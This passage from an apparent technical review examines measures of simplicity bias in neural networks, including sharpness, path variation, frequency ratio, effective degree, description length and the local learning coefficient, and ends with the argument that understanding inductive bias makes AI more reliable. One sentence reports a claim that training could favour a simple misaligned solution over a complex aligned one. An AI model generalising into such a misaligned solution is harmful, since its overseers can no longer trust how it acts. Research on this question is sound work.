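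They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without standard techniques for improving generalisation. The plain networks were the flattest, yet they had a generalisation gap of 28.1 percentage points and classified only 58.6% of corrupted images correctly. Networks trained with data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation, a method designed to find flat solutions, had a gap of 6.9 points and classified 71.4% correctly. These networks were more than a hundred times as sharp as the plain ones by one measure that is unaffected by rescaling between layers. However, the plain networks fitted all their training images, while the others fitted only about 98%. Loss curvature shrinks as a classifier becomes more confident about examples it already gets right, so some of the difference in sharpness may reflect how closely each network fitted the data.

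Some recent results also favour flatness. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, trained transformers to tell two kinds of particle-collision debris apart, with and without a penalty for breaking a symmetry of physics. The penalty reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue to 8% of its value without the penalty. On a kind of particle absent from training, accuracy was 78.4% with the penalty and 76.6% without it. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs with the penalty, and the symmetry could improve generalisation whether or not it also flattens the loss.

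*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) measures sharpness separately for each layer. This layer-wise measure tracked performance when researchers blended the parameters of an original CLIP model with those of a fine-tuned one, while overall sharpness did not. Sharpness may therefore be informative in particular settings, but a low value is not good evidence that a network is simple or reliable.

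### Path variation

Measures based on outputs avoid the rescaling problem, since two networks that compute the same function get the same value. But an image classifier has far too many possible inputs to check them all. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* handles this with interpolation paths, which are straight lines between two inputs. Along one such path, a photograph of a cat might gradually fade into one of a truck. The researchers record one of the network's outputs at evenly spaced points on each path, add up the sizes of the changes from each point to the next, and average the totals over many pairs of training examples. This average is the path variation (formally, total variation), and higher values mean a more complex function.

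The path variation is 1 if an output rises steadily from 0 to 1, and 3 if it rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* reports that path variation closely follows a measure based on the frequencies in the network's function and is much easier to implement. On a dataset of house numbers, however, networks with equal path variation but different activation functions had different accuracy, so the measure does not capture everything that affects accuracy.

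The main weakness of path variation is that it mixes up complexity with the size of the output. A straight line from 0 to 3 has a path variation of 3, the same as the zigzag. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* makes a general version of this criticism, showing that a small change to the input can cause a large change in the output either because the function bends a lot or because its slope is steep. A low value is equally ambiguous, since the network may be simple or may just respond weakly to every input.

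### The ratio of low to high frequencies

The same study proposes a measure for images that does not depend on the overall size of the output. Any image is a sum of patterns at different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur or film grain. The researchers take two images from different classes and gradually add one frequency band of the second image to the first while keeping the first image's other bands. They add up the changes in the network's output along this path, as before, and divide by the distance between the two images in that band. The result is the network's sensitivity S to that band, and the measure is

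frequency ratio = S(low) / S(high)

The low band covers the bottom 25% of the frequency range and the high band the top 20%. The researchers take a higher ratio to mean a stronger simplicity bias. Doubling all the network's outputs doubles both sensitivities, so the ratio stays the same.

They tested the measure on CLIP models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, using 2,000 pairs of images in each of three runs. In the ResNet-50 version, they replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with increasingly smooth versions. Path variation stayed at about 0.31 throughout, while the frequency ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Almost all of the rise came from a fall in sensitivity to the high band, from 2.06 to 1.33. Sensitivity to the low band was larger and hardly changed, which is probably why path variation did not reflect the fall.

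The results for other models were less consistent. As ResNet-101's activations became smoother, the ratio rose from 0.57 to 0.64, fell to 0.58, then rose to 0.85 and 1.34. The study suggests that numerical instability caused the dip. For an image transformer, the researchers instead changed the scale of a normalisation step, and the ratio rose steadily from 2.64 to 3.31.

This shows that the frequency ratio detects a change that path variation misses, but not that the change is one in simplicity. The researchers expected smoother activations to make the network simpler, and they count the measure as valid because it moved in the expected direction. That reasoning holds only if low frequency means simple, and there are clear exceptions. A classifier that adds up an image's pixels with alternating plus and minus signs detects fine checkerboards. It is linear, so by most definitions it is about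 as simple as a classifier can be, but it responds almost only to high frequencies and has a ratio near zero. Conversely, detecting whether exactly one of an image's two halves is bright requires only low frequencies, but no linear classifier can do it.

The frequencies here describe patterns within a single image. The earlier finding that networks learn slow waves first concerns a different property, how quickly the output changes as the input changes, so it doesn't answer the question here. The two properties are related in natural photographs, where fine detail can change a lot without changing what the picture shows.

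The measure's ranking of architectures is also unstable. After fine-tuning, ResNet-50 had a much higher ratio than ResNet-101. Before fine-tuning, their average sensitivities across five datasets imply a slightly lower ratio for ResNet-50, about 0.47 against 0.54. The study says in one place that ResNet-101 has the stronger simplicity bias and in another that ResNet-50 does.

### Effective degree

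Zhang and colleagues also use interpolation paths, but they measure how much the output bends along a path by fitting a polynomial (a sum of powers such as 2 + 3x − x²) to it. A straight line has degree 1, a curve with one bend can have degree 2, and more complicated curves need higher degrees.

The degree itself would be a poor measure, because a tiny contribution from a high power counts as much as a large one. By that standard, x + 0.001x⁴⁰ has degree 40, although it is nearly a straight line between −1 and 1. Effective degree instead weights each degree by the size of its coefficient. The calculation has four steps:

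1. Pick two inputs from the data and run the network at many points on the path between them. A position α on the path runs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other.
2. Set x = 2α − 1, so that x runs from −1 to 1, and fit the output with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, c₀ + c₁T₁(x) + c₂T₂(x) + … + c_K T_K(x).
3. Compute the effective degree, ED = Σ k|c_k|, or the normalised version, Σ k|c_k| / Σ |c_k|.
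4. Average the result over many paths.

The first Chebyshev polynomials are T₁ = x, T₂ = 2x² − 1 and T₃ = 4x³ − 3x. Each T_k crosses the whole range between −1 and 1 exactly k times. Chebyshev polynomials differ enough from one another to give stable coefficients, whereas ordinary powers such as x⁵ and x⁷ are so similar that a fit can easily swap them. Clustering the sample points near the ends of the path also helps stabilize the coefficients.

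If all the weight is on degree 1, the normalised effective degree is 1. If degrees 1 and 5 have equal weight, it is (1 + 5)/2 = 3. The constant term c₀ counts as degree 0 and lowers the average, so the value for a straight line can be below 1. For example, a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1 is 0.5 + 0.5T₁, so its normalised effective degree is 0.5.

The normalised version can separate the two functions that path variation could not. The straight line from 0 to 3 is 1.5 + 1.5T₁, and a smooth version of the zigzag is 0.5 + 0.5T₃. Their normalised effective degrees are 0.5 and 1.5. The unnormalised version gives 1.5 for both, so it cannot separate them either. It is closely related to path variation. T_k crosses a range of 2 exactly k times, so its path variation is 2k, and the path variation of the whole fitted curve is at most twice its unnormalised effective degree. Zhang and colleagues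 limit the problem by applying the unnormalised version to probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1.

Measuring a function only along straight paths could miss some of its complexity. For example, the product of two inputs has degree 2, but it is linear along any path that changes only one of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that for polynomials, paths between randomly drawn points almost never lose degree in this way. The proof covers ordinary degree, and neural networks are usually not polynomials, so the researchers also trained networks to reproduce polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 5. The networks' effective degrees were 0.72, 1.17 and 2.92, which are in the right order but are not degrees in the usual sense.

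Effective degree comes closest to meeting all three demands. It needs only inputs that can be blended. For text, the paths can run between the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, since the words themselves can't be blended. The fitted coefficients also have gradients, so effective degree can serve as a training penalty. The table compares the measures, with the three demands in the middle columns.

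| Measure | Computed from | Where it applies | Cost | Training objective? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | Parameters | Any network | Very low | Yes (weight decay) | Rescaling changes it |
| Sharpness | Parameters and training loss | Any network | Moderate to high | Yes, approximately | Rescaling changes it |
| Adaptive sharpness | Parameters and training loss | Any network | Moderate to high | Yes, approximately | Predicts poorly in large models |
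| Path variation | Outputs | Inputs that can be blended | Moderate | In principle | Confuses steep with complex |
| Frequency ratio | Outputs | Images | Moderate | In principle | Assumes low frequency is simple |
| Effective degree | Outputs | Inputs that can be blended | Moderate | Yes | Covers only paths between data points |

### Effective degree and the generalisation gap

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay, and averaged three runs of each. The linear correlation between effective degree and the generalisation gap was 0.94. Ordinary and adaptive sharpness had weaker correlations with the gap, and networks with larger parameter norms tended to have smaller gaps. The results for a small image transformer were similar.

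They also measured CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, some of which had been trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Because mixup directly trains a network to behave simply along interpolation paths, they analysed the models trained with and without it separately. In both groups, models with a higher effective degree had larger gaps, while sharper models had smaller ones. The sharpness result agrees with the poor results that Andriushchenko and colleagues had found for sharpness on CLIP.

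The figure of 0.94 probably overstates the measure's performance somewhat. It is the better of the results for the normalised and unnormalised versions, although the researchers gave sharpness a similar advantage by reporting its best result over several nudge sizes. A bigger concern is that the 27 combinations vary only three settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that settings such as learning rate and batch size often have their effect by changing the amount of random noise in SGD. A measure that tracked this noise could correlate well with the gap even if it had little to do with simplicity. The positive result on CLIP makes this less likely, since sharpness also tracks the learning rate but its correlation with the gap has the wrong sign there.

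### Generalising long after memorising

On some arithmetic tasks, networks first memorise the training data and switch to the general rule late in training. This switch, called grokking, is a useful test for a measure of simplicity because the network's accuracy on the training data stays the same while the function it computes changes.

Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 30% of the possible division questions in arithmetic modulo 97 and tested it on others. This arithmetic uses the numbers 0 to 96 and keeps only remainders after division by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The network could memorise the training answers, but only the general rule would help with the other questions.

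Effective degree rose while the network memorised, peaked near the point where the loss on unseen questions dropped, and then fell. By this measure, the usual order of learning, from simple to complex, holds only for the first part of training. The parameter norm rose throughout. The network was trained without weight decay, so a penalty shrinking its weights cannot explain why it found the rule. Sharpness either fell early or fluctuated without a clear pattern.

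Sharpness may still matter for grokking. Mason-Williams and colleagues cite a study by Han and colleagues (2025) in which preventing a network from becoming flatter, by a measure that ignores rescaling, made it harder for the network to move beyond memorising. The delay between memorising and generalising also depends on the architecture. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* found that activation functions learned for grokking tasks can remove this delay, which suggests that ordinary networks memorise first because the arithmetic rule is a poor match for their inductive bias.

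Effective degree describes the transition well, but nobody has shown that a developer could use it to predict the transition. The experiment covers one small task, and a peak is visible only once the value has started to fall.

### From the generalisation gap to new conditions

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data from the same distribution, so predicting it is different from predicting behaviour after a distribution shift. A network can also have a small gap and low accuracy. One that always answers "cat" has an effective degree of zero and a gap of about zero, but it misclassifies every input that isn't a cat.

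The networks that used only the digit in the joined images of digits and vehicles are a more realistic example. They had almost no generalisation gap, so a measure that predicted the gap perfectly would have given them an excellent score, even though their accuracy fell to chance when the digits were shuffled.

Effective degree might still be related to performance after a distribution shift. Using it as a training penalty improved some CLIP models' performance on unusual images, but the correlation tests did not check whether it is related to accuracy on such images across already trained networks. Researchers who compared sharpness with performance after a shift found no relationship in BERT, while in CLIP sharper networks tended to perform better, the opposite of what was expected.

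A single number for simplicity also doesn't show which feature the network uses. One bird classifier might rely on the background and another on the bird's shape, yet both outputs could change equally smoothly as one photograph fades into another. The frequency ratio gives a little more information because it shows whether a network responds more to broad patterns or to fine detail. But a background of water and the outline of a duck both contain low frequencies, so a developer would still have to test the network on ducks standing on grass.

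## Description length and the trade with accuracy

Description length and the local learning coefficient put simplicity and accuracy on the same scale, so they can predict when training will find a simpler but less accurate solution. Effective degree and similar measures can't predict this because they measure only simplicity. Description length expresses simplicity and accuracy in bits. The local learning coefficient describes how much of the parameter space around a solution has almost the same loss. Under both measures, the predicted solution can change as the amount of training data grows.

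### Paying for the model and for its errors

Minimum description length is the principle that the best model of a dataset is the one that lets someone state the data in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to state the model. For example, a sender might have photographs with labels, and a receiver only the photographs. The sender transmits a model, then whatever extra information the receiver needs to recover every label. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, the label takes −log2(p) more bits. A yes/no label takes 1 bit if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, about 0.15 bits at 90%, and about 3.3 bits at 10%.

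When labels are noisy, even a perfect model has to pay something for each one. This unavoidable cost is the same for every model, so it drops out of the comparison and only the excess matters. With N training examples, the quantity to minimise is

description length = model cost + N × excess bits per label

The bits that describe the model are counted once, while the extra bits caused by its inaccuracy are added for every example. A simple model therefore gives the shorter total description when data are scarce, even if it is inaccurate, but with enough data a more accurate model does, however complex it is.

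Suppose a bird classifier could use any of three models. A shortcut based on the background takes 200 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.30 bits per label. A robust model based on the bird's shape takes 2,000 bits and has an excess of 0.05. A third model also uses cues specific to the training environments, such as which camera took the picture at each site. It takes 10,000 bits and has no excess. The table shows each model's total in bits.

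| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust model | Model with environment cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,050 | 10,000 |
| 7,200 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 15,200 | 4,500 | 10,000 |
| 160,000 | 48,200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,200 | 52,000 | 10,000 |

The robust model takes 1,800 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.25 bits per label, so their total description lengths are equal at 1,800 / 0.25 = 7,200 examples. The third model takes another 8,000 bits to describe and saves another 0.05 bits per label, so it matches the robust model at 8,000 / 0.05 = 160,000 examples. The robust model has the shortest total description only between these two sizes. Adding data therefore first makes the chosen classifier robust and later makes it fragile again.

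There may be no such range. If the environment cues were easy to learn and the third model took only 2,200 bits to describe, it would give a shorter total description than the shortcut from about 6,700 examples, and the robust model would never give the shortest. A developer can also shift the limits of the range by changing the data. If photographs from more places doubled the shortcut's excess to 0.60 bits per label, the robust model would start to give the shortest total description at about 3,300 examples.

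When two features predict the label equally well, using the more complex one makes the total description longer, however large the dataset. This fits Shah and colleagues' results on the joined pictures of digits and vehicles, where the networks ignored the vehicles.

### Model cost as speed of learning

Listing all of a network's parameters, the obvious way to describe it, takes far too many bits. A small network that Marty and colleagues used has about 850,000 parameters, which take up about 27 million bits at the usual 32 bits each. Their dataset has 280,000 yes/no labels, which can be sent without a model in 280,000 bits. By this count, sending the labels with the network's help would always take more bits than sending them directly. Most of the 27 million bits are unnecessary, because many parameter settings give nearly the same function, but it is hard to work out how many are needed.

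Prequential coding gets around the problem by never sending the parameters. The sender and receiver agree in advance on the architecture, the starting parameters and the training procedure. They then go through the labels in order:

1. The untrained network predicts the first label, and the sender transmits the bits the receiver needs to recover the true one.
2. Both sides train identical networks on that example and use them to predict the second label.
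3. They retrain on the first two examples, predict the third label, and continue to the end of the dataset.
4. The receiver now has every label and can train the same final network as the sender.
5. To estimate the model cost, they take the total number of bits sent and subtract what the final network would have needed for the same labels.

Written as a formula, the estimate is

model cost ≈ Σᵢ [log2 p_final(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log2 pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

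where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and pᵢ is the network trained on the examples before it. On a graph of loss against the number of training examples, this is the area between the curve and its final level. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.1 bits per label. If the fall takes 500 examples, the area is 225 bits, and if it takes 20,000 examples, the area is 9,000 bits. A simple function, by this measure, is one that the network learns from few examples.

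A function's description length therefore depends on the learner. Copying a binary number, for example, takes a very short program but has a long description for a fully connected network. Pretraining can shorten a function's description. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already learned much of the structure that a complex solution requires, so it can reach that solution with less data. It would also need less data to learn complex cues that are specific to the training environments, so pretraining could lower both ends of the range of dataset sizes in which the robust model wins.

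Retraining after every label would take far too long, so researchers train networks at a few dataset sizes, each a fixed multiple of the last, and use each network to predict the next block of labels.

The sender transmits only labels, so attributing part of the total to the model needs justification. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes this estimate as useful but not rigorous. The total and the amount subtracted are both upper limits on the corresponding Kolmogorov complexities, so their difference need not be an upper limit on anything. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove a narrower result for networks that fit nearly all their training data. On average, the remainder is at least the number of bits needed to pick out the trained parameters from those that the training procedure tends to produce. This justifies the estimate relative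 to a particular training procedure, but not as a measure of the shortest program.

Yang and colleagues also report correlations above 0.9 between the remainder and the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. A strong correlation is partly expected, because the remainder is close to a running total of the gap. It adds up the differences between the loss on labels the network has not yet seen and the final network's loss on labels it was trained on. The remainder is still convenient because it requires no separate test set.

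### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks switch between features at the dataset sizes that description length predicts. As in Colored MNIST, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each image belongs to one of two environments and can carry three kinds of information:

- The digit's shape determines the label, apart from any labels the researchers deliberately flipped.
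- The digit's colour is red or green. Red goes with high digits in one environment and with low digits in the other.
- A watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right-hand edge, comes from a different collection of patterns in each environment. It reveals the environment but says nothing about the label by itself.

In the first scenario there are no informative watermarks, and 75% of the images come from one environment. Colour alone therefore predicts the label 75% of the time, while shape always predicts it. The best colour model needs about 0.81 bits to encode each label. A perfect shape model needs none, but it takes longer to learn. Colour is the familiar kind of shortcut here, and more data should help the network stop relying on it.

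The second scenario has equal numbers of images from both environments, so colour alone is useless for predicting the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape is right at most 85% of the time, and a network using shape still needs about 0.61 bits to encode each label. The colour follows the label after flipping, so a network that memorises all 100 watermarks, 50 for each environment, can combine the environment with the colour and get every label right. In this scenario, more data should shift the network away from using the digit's shape.

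To make the predictions, the researchers trained networks on images in which they had shuffled every feature except one, and estimated the description length of a model using that feature from how fast the loss fell. They used the loss on the original data as the description length per label. They also counted partly trained networks as candidates, since a network may learn only the rough outline of the digits. For each dataset size, they predicted that networks would rely on the feature used by the candidate with the shortest total description length. They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes and used the shuffling test to find which feature each one relied on.

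The networks switched close to the predicted sizes in both scenarios. In the second, they relied on shape most at intermediate sizes, then moved to the watermarks. Across different amounts of noise and numbers of watermarks, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. Networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it was noisier, and started using the watermarks later when there were more to memorise.

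This is good evidence that the trade between complexity and accuracy is real, at least in small networks. It is weaker evidence for an independent notion of simplicity, because the predictions come from the learning curves of the same kind of network. The experiment shows that the speed at which a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it uses when the features compete. To make such a prediction, a developer also has to know all the candidate features and be able to shuffle them separately, so the method can't be applied to shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

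Marty and colleagues point out other limits. Their candidate models use separate features, so the theory predicts an abrupt switch. The real networks changed gradually, probably because a mixture of two features does better than either alone near the switching point. In natural data, features overlap and most are only partly predictive, so there may be no single dominant feature to predict. The method also requires training a new network from scratch for every point on a learning curve, so the researchers used only small images and a plain network with two hidden layers.

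Paren's parity experiments suggest another limit of the description-length theory. Training transformers on new examples in every batch often made them worse at using the one feature that was always right, whereas the theory predicts that they should use that feature once there is enough data. This prediction depends on the learner finding the solution with the lowest total description length, but gradient descent may fail to find a parity function even when that function would give the lowest total.

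### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can use singular learning theory to measure complexity from the loss around a particular solution, without comparing learning curves. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models such as neural networks, whose parameter counts overstate their complexity.

Take a solution at a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε gets smaller, the volume shrinks approximately as

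V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (The full formula also has a factor that depends on log ε.) The table gives three examples with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and a minimum at zero.

| Loss above the minimum | Region with loss below ε | λ | Shrinkage when ε falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | Disc | 1 | 10,000-fold |
| w₁² | Strip | 1/2 | 100-fold |
| w₁⁴ | Wider strip | 1/4 | 10-fold |

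In the first example, both parameters matter, and λ is half the number of parameters, as in classical statistical models. In the second, w₂ has no effect on the loss, so the model behaves as if it had only one parameter. In the third, w₁ matters but does not have to be very precise, and λ is lower still. 2λ can be read as an effective number of parameters, which need not be a whole number.

Multiplying the loss by 100 makes each minimum with a nonzero second derivative 100 times as sharp but leaves λ unchanged. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) shows that λ also stays the same under very general changes of parameters, so it avoids the rescaling problem that makes sharpness unreliable.

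Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of parameters, so researchers sample the surroundings. Starting from the trained parameters, they take many small gradient steps with random noise added, plus a weak pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at the start)

where n is the number of training examples and β sets the noise, with higher values meaning less of it. If the pull is negligible, the walk visits each setting with a probability proportional to e^(−nβ × loss). For a single parameter with loss w², the average loss along the walk is then 1/(2nβ), and the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴ the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. A parameter that does not affect the loss adds nothing. These values match the ones in the table.

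### The condition for the simpler solution to win

The coefficient enters the trade with accuracy through Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one parameter setting. It gives every setting a weight, equal to its prior probability times e^(−n × loss), and prefers the regions with the largest total weight. For the region around a solution, minus the logarithm of this total is approximately

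n × loss + λ log n

and the region with the lowest value wins. The second term comes from the volume. Once a setting's loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum, its weight starts to become negligible, so the total depends mainly on the volume of settings within 1/n of the minimum. That volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, and minus its logarithm is λ log n, apart from a constant.

Now compare a simple solution with a more accurate but more complex one. Let Δℓ be the extra loss of the simple solution and Δλ the extra coefficient of the complex one. The simple solution wins as long as its penalty for inaccuracy is smaller than its advantage in complexity:

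n × Δℓ < Δλ × log n

Dividing both sides by Δℓ and by log n gives

n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ

Suppose the coefficients differ by 50 and the losses by 0.01. The right-hand side is then 5,000, which n / log n reaches near n = 54,500 (using natural logarithms). With 10,000 examples, the simple solution's higher loss counts 100 against it and its lower coefficient counts 460 in its favour, so it wins. With 100,000 examples, the figures are 1,000 and 576, so the complex solution wins.

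The result resembles the one from description length, except that the penalty for complexity grows slowly with the amount of data, because more data justify specifying the parameters more precisely. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can decide the outcome when n is small or the two solutions are closely matched. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues derive the same condition and argue that it could make training favour a simple misaligned solution over a complex aligned one.

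### Transformers that generalise before they memorise

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) looked for this trade in transformers with two layers and 2.65 million parameters. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs of an input x, which was a list of eight numbers, and an output y. Each y was a weighted sum of the eight numbers in its x, plus noise, and the weights stayed the same throughout the sequence. The transformer had to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. The eight weights are called the task. The researchers fixed a pool of M tasks in advance, and every training sequence used one of them.

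Two strategies work well. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the weights from the pairs seen so far and works equally well on tasks outside the pool. The memorising strategy stores all M tasks and identifies which one the current sequence comes from. Memorising is always more accurate on the training tasks, but as the pool grows, its advantage shrinks and it has to store more.

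The outcome depended on the size of the pool. With very few tasks, the transformers went straight to memorising. With between 16 and 128, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their error on new tasks fell and later rose again. With 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there. Pools of 182 and 256 tasks gave results in between.

This is roughly what the theory predicts if ridge regression is the simpler solution for all but the smallest pools. Estimates of the coefficient supported this: among transformers that ended up memorising, it rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the pool size where the temporary generalising began. Beyond 32 tasks, however, the coefficient stopped rising, which the theory had not predicted. Carroll and colleagues suggest that those transformers may have memorised the tasks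 incompletely.

The test has a gap because the researchers could estimate the coefficient only for networks that had finished training. They estimated the value for ridge regression from transformers trained on large pools and compared it with the value for memorising transformers trained on small pools. The coefficient also depends on the data, so ridge regression might have a different value on a small pool. The researchers predicted the order of events but not the training step at which the switch would occur.

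Its results for the largest pools are also hard to explain with the theory. Memorising should eventually replace ridge regression as long as it is even slightly more accurate, but these transformers never switched. They may have been too small to store so many tasks, or training may have been too short. Gradient descent may also differ from Bayesian learning here.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, made the test quantitative. They studied regression and two other tasks, and measured each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and stored data with ordinary file compressors. Their model mixes the two strategies' predictions, using weights that depend on each strategy's loss and complexity and on the length of training. They fitted the model's three adjustable numbers to part of the data for each setting. The mixture closely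 matched the transformers' outputs, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression (1 is a perfect match). It also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks.

One of the three adjustable parameters sets how heavily complexity counts, so this result supports the general idea that networks trade accuracy against complexity more than it supports this particular measure of complexity. The fitted complexity penalty was smaller in wider networks, which memorised more readily. If this holds elsewhere, larger models may have a weaker preference for simple solutions. The comparison covers only sequences from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues describe studying behaviour on new tasks as an important next step.

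A difference in learning speed is another possible explanation, besides a trade between loss and complexity. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) proposes that separate parts of a network learn to memorise and to generalise, and that each slows down once the other has removed much of the loss. The part that learns faster dominates, as in gradient starvation. In a one-layer model with no penalty on complexity, this mechanism reproduced several effects that other researchers had seen in much larger networks. The two explanations are hard to tell apart when the network also learns the simpler strategy faster.

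### Training steps are not data points

In the Bayesian formula, n is the number of examples, but during training the network changes as gradient descent takes more steps, often on the same examples. Carroll and colleagues assume that something like the Bayesian trade also happens over training steps, and they acknowledge that nobody has worked out the principle behind it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that gradient descent does not necessarily find the parameters that a Bayesian learner would consider most probable.

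Grokking shows why the difference matters. The memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, so Δℓ is close to zero and the solution with the lower coefficient should be preferred at any sizeable n. The theory therefore predicts which solution is preferred, but doesn't explain why the network stays so long at the other one. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the coefficient in small networks whose activation function squares its input, and used them to compare memorising and generalising solutions to modular addition. They treat the timing of the switch as a question about the optimiser, which they studied by experiment. Estimates of the coefficient during training tracked the onset of generalisation, so the coefficient may be a useful signal even though it does not explain the delay.

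The choice of optimiser raises a similar difficulty. In Dragutinović and colleagues' experiment with 49 pairings, SGD found the common rule and simplified Muon did not. The local learning coefficient depends on the architecture, the data and the solution, but not on how training reached that solution. It can therefore rank the two solutions but cannot explain why the optimisers reached different ones. Prequential coding handles the choice of optimiser better, because changing the optimiser changes the learning curve and therefore the model's description length.

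### Compressing language models

If a low coefficient means that parameters need little precision, networks with low coefficients should be easy to compress. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove that there is a two-part code, of the kind used in minimum description length, whose total length exceeds the best achievable length by about λ log n. The code gives shorter descriptions to functions that take up more of the parameter space. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true source of the data exactly and that the examples are independent. The independence assumption describes running text poorly.

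They tested the idea on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by rounding every parameter to one of a limited number of values. At many points in each model's training, they found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² of at least 0.98).

That is a closer match than any measure of sharpness achieved with test error, but with a different quantity. The coefficient and the number of values both tend to rise as a model trains, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The straight lines also leave out some points in training. Other methods of compression gave less regular results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, compressibility mostly followed the coefficient but levelled off late in training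 for the largest model.

The estimates themselves are uncertain at this scale. Urdshals and colleagues report that the results depend on the noise setting β, that the mathematical guarantees for the sampling method do not cover all neural networks, and that the estimates come out in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. Their theory relates the coefficient to the precision that each parameter needs:

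bits per parameter ≈ (λ / d) × log2(1/ε)

Here d is the number of parameters and ε is the tolerated rise in loss. With λ = 500, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, the result is less than a ten-millionth of a bit, far below what rounding requires in practice. The formula is only approximate, especially for a tolerance as large as 0.5, but the estimates clearly can't be literal counts of effective parameters. Comparing them within one model during training, with all settings fixed, is safer than comparing them across models. A single estimate for the largest Pythia model takes about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

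### Simple solutions need not be short programs

The coefficient is connected with description length, and *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) gave an early sketch of how it relates to program length. Murfet's essay *Simple versus Short* shows that a low coefficient does not always mean a short program.

The essay considers a machine that reads a program symbol by symbol and sometimes misreads one. The parameters are the error rates for the symbols, and the correct program is the point where they are all zero. A symbol the program never uses adds nothing to the coefficient, because misreading it has no effect. Shorter programs therefore tend to have lower coefficients, other things being equal.

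Some programs can also recover from errors, for example by running a calculation several times and taking the majority answer. The output is then wrong only if several misreadings occur together. The loss therefore rises more slowly as the error rate increases from zero, much as w⁴ rises more slowly than w² near zero. The symbol is still in use, but it adds less to the coefficient. Of two programs that are equally long and equally accurate, a Bayesian learner will prefer the one that corrects its errors. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) develops the argument formally and shows that error correction puts an upper limit on the coefficient.

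The theorem by Urdshals and colleagues does not contradict this, because their code measures length by volume in the model's parameter space, not by the number of symbols in a program. A function can have a short description in that code because it needs few parameters or because it tolerates errors in many of them. *Simple versus Short* does not settle whether gradient descent also favors error correction. It suggests looking at the "backup heads" of transformers, which are attention heads that take over when others fail.

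## The argument that understanding the bias makes AI more reliable

The case for studying simplicity bias as a route to reliable AI has five premises:

1. Training data do not fix what a model does on new inputs.
2. Inductive bias decides which of the fitting functions the model ends up with.
3. Simplicity is a large part of that bias.
4. Researchers can measure it on the systems people use.
5. Knowing it lets developers predict or steer what a model does on new inputs.

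The conclusion that understanding the bias makes AI systems more reliable depends on every premise in the argument. Its advocates differ in which premises they assert and how firmly.

### Who makes the argument

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funds AI safety research, comes close to stating the whole argument. It treats the first two premises as settled, namely that infinitely many functions match the training data and that inductive bias, more than the training loss, governs how a model acts in use. It traces this bias to the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the data, the way text is split into tokens, regularisation and the setup in which the model runs. The agenda is nearly as firm about the last premise. It argues that because the most advanced models in use are hard to interpret, understanding and steering their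 biases is "the most practical way" to prevent harmful generalisation.

However, UK AISI does not claim that the bias is mainly towards simplicity. One of its open questions is whether complexity measures such as the local learning coefficient can predict changes in a model's honesty. UK AISI therefore supports a more general argument about inductive bias of any kind, with simplicity as one candidate.

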